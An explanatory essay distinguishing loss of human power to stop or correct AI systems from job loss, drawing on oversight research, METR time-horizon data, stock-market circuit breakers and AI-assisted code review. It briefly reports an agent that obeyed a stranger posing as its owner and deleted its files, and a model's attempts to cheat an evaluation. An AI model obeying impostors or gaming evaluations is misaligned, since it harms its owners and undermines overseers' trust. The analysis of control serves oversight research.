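# Human Intervention in Fast-Improving AI Systems, and Why It Is a Separate Question from Job Loss

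## How losing the ability to stop AI differs from losing jobs to it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of arrangements that let people watch an AI system, judge what it does and act on that judgement. An intervention is the act of stopping, limiting, reversing or correcting what the system is doing. Job displacement is the loss of paid work, or of demand for it, because machines do the tasks. A country's employment level does not show whether its people still control its machines, because people can lose the power to halt a harmful system while they all still have jobs, and a system that any supervisor could switch off can still put people out of work.

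*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Oversight, in this account, consists of monitoring and intervening. To intervene, the overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something calls for action, and enough influence over the system to carry the action out. An engineer who can see a fault but has no access to the machine lacks the influence, and a guard who has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it lacks the understanding.

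Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the words differently. They use "control" only for operational measures that act before or during a system's work, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the event. More importantly, they conclude that any oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately depends on control, since watching a system does not by itself prevent harm.

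### Stopping, correcting and slowing down

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses "intervention" in a narrow sense, for a temporary and unplanned change to an automated process, after which the automation takes over again. Its example is a driver who halts a self-parking car while a group of preschool children passes, then lets it carry on. Under this definition, an emergency shutdown is not an intervention because it ends the process, and reconfiguring the system is not one because the change lasts. Gaube and colleagues count both halting a process and retraining a system as interventions. Their broader usage suits questions of governance better, since anyone who asks whether people can still intervene wants to know about all of these acts, although the differences between them still matter.

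Stopping a system halts its activity but doesn't fix the fault, so the same error may come back on restart. Correcting the system means changing an output, an instruction or the model itself, which people can sometimes do while it runs. Correction tends to take longer because someone first has to work out what went wrong, and stopping the system gives them time to do that.

Slowing AI development is another separate issue. It affects models that a company has yet to train or release, but not AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools such as code, browsers and online services) that are already running. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed coordinated checkpoints for the development of new capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) is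 a law professor's study of how legal systems arrange for people to halt dangerous machines. Perez points out that such proposals leave unresolved how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

### Two different losses

A person who loses a job loses income, and often skills and standing. The ability to intervene is a power to act on a system, and the people who lose it may include many who never worked anywhere near that system. Employees know when they have lost their jobs, but the loss of the ability to intervene can go unnoticed for years, because nobody finds out that a stop no longer works until somebody tries to use it.

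Losing jobs to AI and losing the ability to stop it also need different measurements. Labour statistics track displacement, imperfectly, through employment, hours and pay. Supervision of AI has no such settled measures, and Manheim and Homewood call the development of such metrics rudimentary. As a simple starting point, they suggest multiplying the share of activity that overseers cover by the share of failures they detect and the share of those they repair. In a hypothetical example, a team that covers 90 percent of a system's activity, detects 80 percent of the failures within it and repairs half of those would repair only 36 percent of all failures. Other options are to time a test shutdown or to count how often anyone stopped the system, as Perez does for some 1,400 reported incidents.

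The two harms also arrive at different speeds. In *When Will They Take Our Jobs?*, the blogger thezvi expects that much human employment could survive a transitional period of perhaps 10 to 20 years, with unemployment rising steadily through the second half. That is fast by the standards of economic history, but it leaves time for legislation. Perez is concerned with rapid physical harms, where a stop command that is seconds late may come after the damage.

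The 10-to-20-year forecast in the same blog post is conditional on humans staying in control, which thezvi does not expect by default. The post complains that most scenarios about AI and employment rely on the same assumption without stating it. If that is right, a forecast that jobs will survive cannot be used as evidence that humans will stay in control, because it already assumes they will.

The two losses can therefore occur in any combination:

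| | People can still intervene | People can no longer intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs kept | A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient's scan | A clerk draws a salary for approving automated decisions and has no real means of refusing one |
| Jobs lost | Software replaces a firm's purchasing clerks, but a manager can still change or cancel any order | Software replaces welfare caseworkers and cuts off payments that nobody in the office can restore |

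The radiologist example comes from Gaube and colleagues. The clerk comes from Manheim and Homewood, who describe people whose only job is to approve decisions a computer has already made, which makes an essentially automated process look as if humans oversee it. The bottom row adapts two of Herrmann's cases, automated ordering in warehouses and automated detection of welfare fraud, with the job losses added for illustration.

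A clerk who approves AI decisions without being able to follow them still counts as employed in labour statistics, and a compliance officer can point to the clerk as a human in the loop, so both of the usual indicators look healthy. Software developers who review more AI-written code than they can follow may be moving towards the same position.

The two problems also need different remedies. Retraining might help the purchasing clerks and income support might help the caseworkers, but neither gives anyone the power to restore a payment. A well-tested off switch on the purchasing software does not make up the lost wages of the clerks the software replaced.

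The two problems overlap in places. California's law of September 2026 requires a human decision in dismissals, so a person can intervene in a decision about someone's job. This gives the employee a person to argue with, but it does not protect the job itself, since a manager can consider the software's recommendation carefully and agree with it. Nor does it give anyone the power to halt an AI agent that is doing other work. The requirement also achieves little if the manager is in the position of the approving clerk.

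Oversight posts are also jobs, so a company that dismisses the people who watch its AI systems can cause job loss and lose the ability to stop those systems at the same time. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people whose labour nobody needs will, in the longer run, lose the leverage that keeps institutions responsive to them. If this argument is sound, job loss helps cause the loss of control, but the two problems would still need separate remedies, as smoking and lung cancer do.

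### When a system works faster than people can respond

People call AI "fast" for two largely unrelated reasons. A system may operate too quickly for anyone to react in time, or successive versions may improve so quickly that the assumptions behind their oversight no longer hold. An old, unchanging machine can be fast in the first sense. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too quickly for a human to supervise, so engineers build in the limits beforehand.

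For operating speed there is a basic condition. Let $D$ be the time people need to detect a problem, $J$ the time they need to judge what to do, and $A$ the time they need to carry it out. Let $H$ be the time until the harm cannot be undone, with both clocks starting when the harmful activity starts. Intervention can prevent irreversible harm only if

$$D + J + A < H.$$

Manheim and Homewood describe the failure of this condition as a speed mismatch, in which harm occurs before a person has time to understand and react.

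Suppose a maintenance agent at an insurance company begins to overwrite customer records by mistake and will reach the last clean backup after four hours. The staff need 30 minutes to detect the error, 20 to decide on a shutdown and 10 to carry it out, so they stop the agent with three hours to spare. The company then installs a version that does the same work eight times faster. If it makes the same mistake, it reaches the last backup after 30 minutes, just as the staff detect the error. Their shutdown comes half an hour too late, although nobody has lost a job and the same people are working the same shift at the same pay.

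Training the staff to decide and act instantly would not have helped, because detection alone takes the whole half hour. The one-hour response was adequate for any speed-up of less than four times, and the company could have worked that out before installing the upgrade. The company could detect errors sooner, or let an automatic rule halt the agent before a person has looked, as stock exchanges do with trading. It could also make $H$ longer by capping the agent's speed or keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach. A long $H$ helps banks discover fraudulent transfers in time to reverse them.

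Perez makes a similar point with trains. A regulator cannot make a train stop sooner than its brakes allow, but it can impose speed limits and minimum distances between trains so that they can stop in time.

In practice, $H$ is often the least certain of the four quantities, and people tend to learn its value from the first accident. Estimates of response time also deserve some suspicion. The inequality should use the response time on a bad night, when the senior engineer is asleep, and a daytime drill doesn't measure that.

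Agents are already fast enough for the inequality to matter. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete successfully.

### When a system improves faster than its oversight

Every oversight arrangement rests on assumptions about the system and its use. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on someone on board who can take the wheel in heavy rain. The plan fails when somebody uses the car to transport children, even though the car itself has not improved. Improvements to an AI model can also break the assumptions behind its controls. A company may have approved an agent on the understanding that it gets stuck after about an hour and asks for help, but the next model may not get stuck. Manheim and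 Homewood call the general problem a treadmill effect, in which models improve and the methods for diagnosing their faults fall behind.

The best-known measure of the pace is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a human expert needs for each. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, in units of human working time, not how long the agent takes, so it has no direct bearing on $H$.

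In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In the January results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from that November, had one of 320 minutes. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its figures. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Newsroom America's later *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a somewhat slower rate, with a doubling every four months.

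Suppose a company reviews its controls once a year. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{T/d}$ over the $T$ months between reviews. With $d = 4$ and $T = 12$, it grows eightfold. Controls that suited an agent with a two-hour horizon would, by the next review, apply to an agent with a sixteen-hour horizon, which is about where METR's notice says its measurements stop being reliable. The reviewers would then be updating the controls late and without a reliable measurement of the agent's horizon. At the January doubling time of 89 days, the horizon would grow about seventeenfold in a year.

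Eightfold growth in the horizon matters for oversight because controls depend on what an agent can do unaided, and by this measure that changes a good deal between annual reviews. It does not mean that AI is eight times as fast or as dangerous, or that eight times as many jobs are at risk. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its human comparison is someone with little context, such as a new hire, its tasks come from a few technical fields, and most jobs involve other people and standards of success that no program can score.

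The eightfold figure is less certain than it looks. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that one way of correcting for errors in the task lengths would lower the 50 percent horizons of the leading models by about 30 percent, and it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent. If the error lowered all horizons by the same proportion, the doubling time and the eightfold growth would not change. They would change if the error grew as models neared the limit of the task set, which is where METR expects the bias. Horizons also differ between fields by orders of magnitude. In a January note on limitations, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to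 cheat.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, models are still improving exponentially at some things but remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

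Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the growth rate. He argues that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that development at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, is going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models help with the work. Outsiders can do little to check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found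 most informative.

If the sceptics are right and the true doubling time for real work is a year, an annual review has to cover a doubling instead of an eightfold change. That is much more manageable, though the controls will still have been designed for a weaker system than the one in use. Whatever the doubling time, a company can keep up with the changes by reviewing its controls whenever it installs a new model, grants a new permission or puts the system to a new use.

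### Perez's four questions

The response-time condition does not specify what people need in order to respond. Perez addresses this with four questions, which he asks about every arrangement for stopping a machine, from escalators to AI agents: what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

Perez uses the term "technical affordances" for what can be stopped, where and how quickly. For an AI agent, these depend on the distinction between the model and the program that runs it. To send an email, the model only outputs a request, and the email is not sent unless the program that holds the account executes it. People can therefore halt the agent at the program, whatever the model produces, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. Stopping a system may also do damage. An abrupt shutdown of a chemical plant can cause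 the release it was supposed to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in sequence.

"Interruption authority" concerns who may order the stop, under what conditions and against whose objection. Too little of it leaves everyone waiting for permission, but loose authority is also dangerous. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger took on the display name of an agent's owner and ordered the agent to delete its files, give the stranger administrator rights and shut itself down, all of which it did.

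The "epistemic trigger" is the evidence that justifies a stop. With an escalator, that evidence is a person in trouble. An agent may instead drift into a violation through small, sensible-looking steps, none of which looks like a reason to stop it. Such drift can still be detectable. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened.

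"Epistemic standing" is about whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop. Anyone watching the escalator can see when it needs to be stopped. With an advanced model, the relevant knowledge may belong to the developer, a customer who has noticed something odd, or an outside evaluator, and they may disagree. The redactions at Anthropic show how uneven this can be, since the company held the evidence and decided how much of it the public would see.

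Each of these questions affects the times in the inequality, regardless of how many people the system has put out of work. If nobody has agreed on a trigger, detection takes longer because people argue about whether the readings mean anything. If authority is unclear, or an expert's warning carries no weight, the decision takes an hour instead of 20 minutes. Poor technical access makes the action itself take longer.

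Good answers to all four questions still do not guarantee that someone will stop the system, as Perez's simplest case shows. Early on 27 February 2026, at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Beside the escalator was a marked stop button that anyone was allowed to press, and recognising the danger took no expertise. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

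## Automated stock trading and the rules that halt it

The US stock market has a stop that works without anyone pressing it, unlike the escalator at Davis station. Exchanges and regulators built it over three decades, after automated trading had repeatedly moved too fast for its human supervisors. Most of those trading systems were older and simpler than today's AI. They followed a programmer's fixed instructions and did not learn, so we can learn from their history about speed of operation, but little about systems that improve.

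### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. The fall accelerated, according to preliminary figures from SEC and CFTC (2010), the US regulators of securities and futures. The broader S&P 500 index was down 1.78 percent at 2:00, 4.35 percent at 2:40, and 8.58 percent between 2:45 and 2:47.

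Some individual securities did far worse. About 14 percent of securities fell at least 10 percent below their 2:40 price, and a few traded at one penny, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that halts all trading when the market falls by a set amount. The working group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

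At about 2:45, the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, dropped so fast that software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) suspended trading for five seconds. The SEC and CFTC date the start of the recovery to that pause. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee also warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

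The stock exchanges had their own circuit breaker, but the Dow never fell the 10 percent needed to trigger it. A 10 percent fall would not have halted trading anyway, because the steep part of the decline began at 2:32 p.m., and after 2:30 the rules of the time required a 20 percent fall.

Working out the cause took much longer than the crash. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010) almost five months later. In 2015, as Encyclopedia.pub recounts, the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with offences that included "spoofing" (placing orders with the intent to cancel them) in the E-mini just before the crash. The software in Chicago acted on the falling price alone, without any of this information.

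### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, staff at Knight Capital left the system running while they looked for the cause of the problem. Knight, a broker, accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, and Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight sent orders to the exchanges through an automated router. For each customer order, the router sent out smaller orders until it had filled the whole amount. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 Knight's programmers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without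 retesting the function. The technician who installed the new code missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began sending Knight staff the first warnings, 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

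When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth reactivated Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

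Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing at the open, so detection was not the main difficulty. However, their monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when the market was busy. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

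The engineers then tried to repair the router while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight had no procedure for halting a malfunctioning router, and the SEC found that the firm's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect such a system from the market. In terms of the response-time condition, Knight spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. A trading group elsewhere in the firm had already solved this problem for some of its strategies, which shut down automatically when they passed set profit-and-loss limits.

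### Limits before the order, bands around the price

To work at the speed of a trading program, a control has to sit between the program and the exchange. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies this idea. It requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold, or that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that it complies with the rule. Because the controls check each order before it reaches the exchange, they can block an order without anyone having to notice a problem.

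The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the router failed. Knight's compliance staff had judged the firm's controls sufficient, but they had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it complied. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading, and it had responded with fixes for that particular mistake. The SEC (2013) settled the case for $12 million, in its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was much larger and probably influenced other brokers more than the settlement did.

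Regulators and exchanges also put limits on the prices of single stocks. Soon after the Flash Crash, Compliance Week reported, the exchanges proposed to pause trading in certain stocks whenever the price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes. They later replaced this with Limit Up/Limit Down, which sets a moving band of permitted prices around each stock and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. The SEC also banned stub quotes, the placeholder offers that market makers posted at absurd prices without expecting anyone to accept them. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the new rules were inadequate on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like stocks) diverged from the value of their holdings.

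### How the market-wide thresholds moved

The market-wide halt is older. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6 percent, and the exchanges had no agreed way to stop trading. The following year they introduced a one-hour halt if the Dow fell 250 points, then about 12 percent of the index, and a two-hour halt if it fell 400. The 250-point trigger stayed the same as the Dow rose, so the halt became about three times as sensitive without anyone deciding that it should. By January 1997, when the exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, a 250-point fall was less than 4 percent of the index.

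On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow, or 4.54 percent, triggered the first market-wide halt. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points and the second trigger closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that neither decline justified a halt, and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. In 1998 the exchanges replaced the point triggers with declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent. The Flash Crash did not reach the lowest of these, so it did not trigger a market-wide halt.

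The present rules date from 2012 and are based on falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. Computers recalculate the thresholds each morning, which prevents the slow drift that occurred under the points system, but people chose the percentages and have revised them several times.

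### The halts of March 2020

The 7 percent trigger fired four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The figures come from the Working Group, and the last two columns show the change in the S&P 500 from the previous close.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
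| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

A central data system receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with the thresholds. If the index crosses a threshold, the system sends a breach message, and the exchanges stop trading in every stock they list. On each of the four days, this halted more than 9,000 securities. After 15 minutes, the exchanges held auctions to find new opening prices, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within another 15 minutes.

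CME staff still halted futures by hand because CME did not receive the stock market's data feed. They acted when they heard the halt announced on a conference call that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had opened beforehand. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded. The staff were expecting the halt and had the authority to impose it, so a manual procedure probably can't be much faster.

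The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members run the mechanism or trade under it, so they had some stake in that conclusion. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a comparison that appears to be independent, reports more mixed results. Prices were more volatile and trading was more expensive right after the market reopened, but the halts increased trading volume and supported purchases of the stocks that had fallen most.

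### Can an approaching halt speed up selling?

Investors may sell as the price nears the threshold for a halt, because a halt would force them to hold their shares while news keeps arriving. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a model of this "magnet effect" by the MIT finance professor Hui Chen and three co-authors. In the model, the price has to drop further to attract buyers, which brings it even closer to the threshold.

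Chen and his co-authors then examined trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume grew and further falls became more likely, all of which the model predicts. But large falls are turbulent under any rules, and only in the model could the researchers observe the same market without a circuit breaker.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5 percent threshold, although its market was already more volatile than the American one. The breaker tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it.

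For the American halts, the Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. It pointed out that on 16 March the index's fall reached 12.18 percent without being drawn to 13, which is relevant. It also pointed out that the index kept falling after each halt, but this is weak evidence of whether people had rushed to sell beforehand. The WFE, the stock exchanges' international trade body, has more direct evidence. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought price falls appeared to accelerate towards the threshold, although it also cited the NYSE's observation that the market mostly settled near 7 percent on three of the four days.

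The question can't be settled from the four halts, because three came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had already hit their overnight limit. On 16 March the market was open for one second. Stocks drifted towards the threshold over a couple of hours only on 18 March. The danger seems real where the threshold is tight, as in China, and unproven at 7 percent in the United States. Chen would prefer a trigger based on signs of disorderly trading, since a market can fall 7 percent for good reasons. Such a trigger might stop fewer healthy markets, but people could dispute whether it had been met, which they can't do with a percentage.

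### Floor jobs and the power to halt

In October 1987, people on crowded trading floors still handled much of the business, and the exchanges had no coordinated rule for halting it. Over the next three decades, electronic trading took over most of the floor's work and eliminated most of its jobs, while the exchanges gained a market-wide halt, pre-trade limits and price bands. A few hours after the fourth halt of March 2020, the NYSE announced that it would close its trading floor from 23 March because of Covid-19. The closure left no one working on the floor but did not change the thresholds for a halt or the authority to halt trading.

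All four halts happened before the floor closed, so they did not test the system with the floor empty. But the index calculation, the breach message and the order to halt do not pass through the floor. The mechanism did need people, but they were on the conference call and at CME.

The reverse happened at Knight. Its traders, engineers and managers were all at work on 1 August 2012, and several were looking at the problem. More such staff would have helped only if one of them had known when to disconnect the router. The halt did not help the floor traders, and saving their jobs would not have solved Knight's problem.

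### What AI agents lack

A stock halt works because orders have to pass through a small number of exchanges that share one set of rules. The halt applies no matter who wrote the trading program or whether its owner is paying attention. AI agents spread over many online services don't all pass through a few shared points like this, and each service can stop only what happens on its own machines.

The trigger is also easier to define for stocks, because everyone can see the same index and tell when it has fallen 7 percent. An AI agent might delete the wrong files, send private data to a stranger or spend too much money, and no single number covers all of these. The exchanges agreed on a standing rule in 1988, but there is no similar rule for halting several companies' agents at once, so someone would first have to establish who was allowed to give the order.

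Pre-trade limits carry over best to AI agents. A company that runs an agent is in much the same position as Knight. It can set the program that executes the agent's requests to refuse any payment above a fixed amount or any deletion of more than a certain number of files, and to cut the connection after repeated refusals. This requires no central exchange, but someone has to connect the limits to the controls, which Knight had not done. The limits also catch only the kinds of harm that someone thought to count.

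Restarting is harder. The market restarts at a fixed time with a standard auction, and the industry rehearses halts four times a year. Preparations for a 2019 test showed that the exchanges had different plans for opening the morning after a full-day halt, and they then made those plans uniform. A 15-minute pause makes sense for a market because the trouble may be panic, which can pass. A faulty agent will usually still be faulty afterward. A 15-minute halt would only have delayed the next order from Knight's eighth server, because the server would still have been faulty.

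## Code review when AI writes most of the code

Nobody at Knight Capital checked the installation that went wrong. Software companies use code review to catch such mistakes, in which someone other than the author examines a change before it goes into use. At some companies, AI now writes most of the code and developers supervise it. They still have jobs, but each has far more to supervise.

To change a program, a developer edits a copy of its code and submits the edits as a pull request, which shows every added and deleted line and a description of the change. Automated tests usually run at this point. Reviewers comment, ask for corrections or approve the request, and after approval the developer merges it into the main codebase. If the merged change causes problems, someone can revert it by submitting another change that restores the old lines.

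Code review lets people intervene before a fault does harm, and a revert lets them correct the fault afterwards. But a revert restores only the code, not the customer records that the faulty code deleted. A revert can also make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month and put no cap on the use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

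Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could measure how each developer's output changed after starting and subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and the most eager developers may have changed other habits at the same time.

By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate of AI's own contribution is lower, a factor of 1.46, and they think few companies offer such favourable conditions. Whatever the cause of the increase, reviewers had to handle all of it. Total volume rose by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests. These figures imply that the number of active developers also grew by roughly half, so job cuts do not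 explain the shortage of reviewers.

The company closed most of the gap with automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as written by AI | near 0% | about 90% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

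The percentages understate the change because the total tripled. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handles 310 in the same time. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but the number without one grew much faster.

Careful review did not get faster either. Among merged requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, with no person involved.

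### What a flat revert rate shows about review

Although human review had declined, he and his colleagues found little sign of damage in merge and revert rates. The share of requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent. The researchers treat this as essentially flat, but it means the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 percent. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all requests.

The merge rate says little about quality once approval has become easier to get. The revert rate is more informative, but it mixes several things together. Let $e$ be the share of submitted changes that contain a serious fault, $m$ the share of those faults that review misses, and $s$ the share of missed faults that somebody later notices and reverts. The revert rate is then roughly

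$$e \times m \times s.$$

Suppose 4 percent of changes are faulty, review misses half of the faults, and half of the missed faults lead to a revert. The revert rate is then 1 percent. Now suppose a better AI model halves the faulty changes to 2 percent, but the reviewers stop reading the code and miss every fault. The revert rate is still 1 percent, even though review has stopped working. If the next model introduces a new kind of fault, the reviewers won't catch it because they are no longer reading the code.

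A fall in $s$ would also keep the rate down. When fewer people understand the code, faults may take longer to surface, and developers with an AI assistant may prefer to patch a fault instead of reverting the change. Bug-fix requests per developer did grow 2.6 times at the company, while requests of all kinds grew 1.8 times. The researchers had no records of the bugs themselves, so they could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code.

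They did test whether developers had to fix AI-written code afterward. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. These developers seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. AI-written changes were also about as likely as others to get a human review, so reviewers were not treating them more lightly.

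He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and that they cannot rule out slower problems such as code that is harder to maintain. Their conclusion seems right, but it leaves open whether the reviewers could still catch a serious fault, because nobody measured $m$.

### AI-written code at Anthropic and elsewhere

Companies count AI-written code in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the share at about 30 percent in April 2025. It also cites a study in *Science* that found that AI wrote about 29 percent of American Python functions on the code-hosting site GitHub. The leading AI companies give much higher figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, attributes more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May to its model Claude, up from low single digits before February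 2025. No outsider has verified Anthropic's figure, which is a share of lines, whereas He and colleagues count pull requests.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to review the code or decide not to. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole process. If a change takes four days to write and one to review, and AI then writes the code instantly, the team can work at most five times as fast unless it also reviews faster or reviews less.

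Anthropic's staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. The company presents this as evidence that the code works, but it could also mean that staff have stopped looking closely. The company's success rate has the same weakness, because another copy of Claude decides whether a session succeeded, partly by whether the user had to make corrections. Better models probably account for much of the improvement, but the figures cannot show how much.

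One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code. These are anecdotes, but the paper also reports that in leading open-source AI projects, output rose while human review comments per line fell, so thinner review is not limited to the company with the productivity target.

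### How developers check an agent's work

Company records show how often people comment on a change, but not how they decide that it is good enough. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, conducted in July and August 2025. Most had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used software agents daily.

Developers did much of the checking before the agent started. Some listed files it must never delete or wrote standing instructions for it. They drafted plans with the agent and divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately. Few watched the agent while it ran. Two found correcting an agent partway through a task inefficient and unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

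After an agent changed the code, developers compared the old and new versions, ran tests or asked another AI model for an opinion. An agent asked to fix one thing might alter others, so a change that took three attempts might need three full reviews. Several developers also found the code harder to follow because they had not written it, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size.

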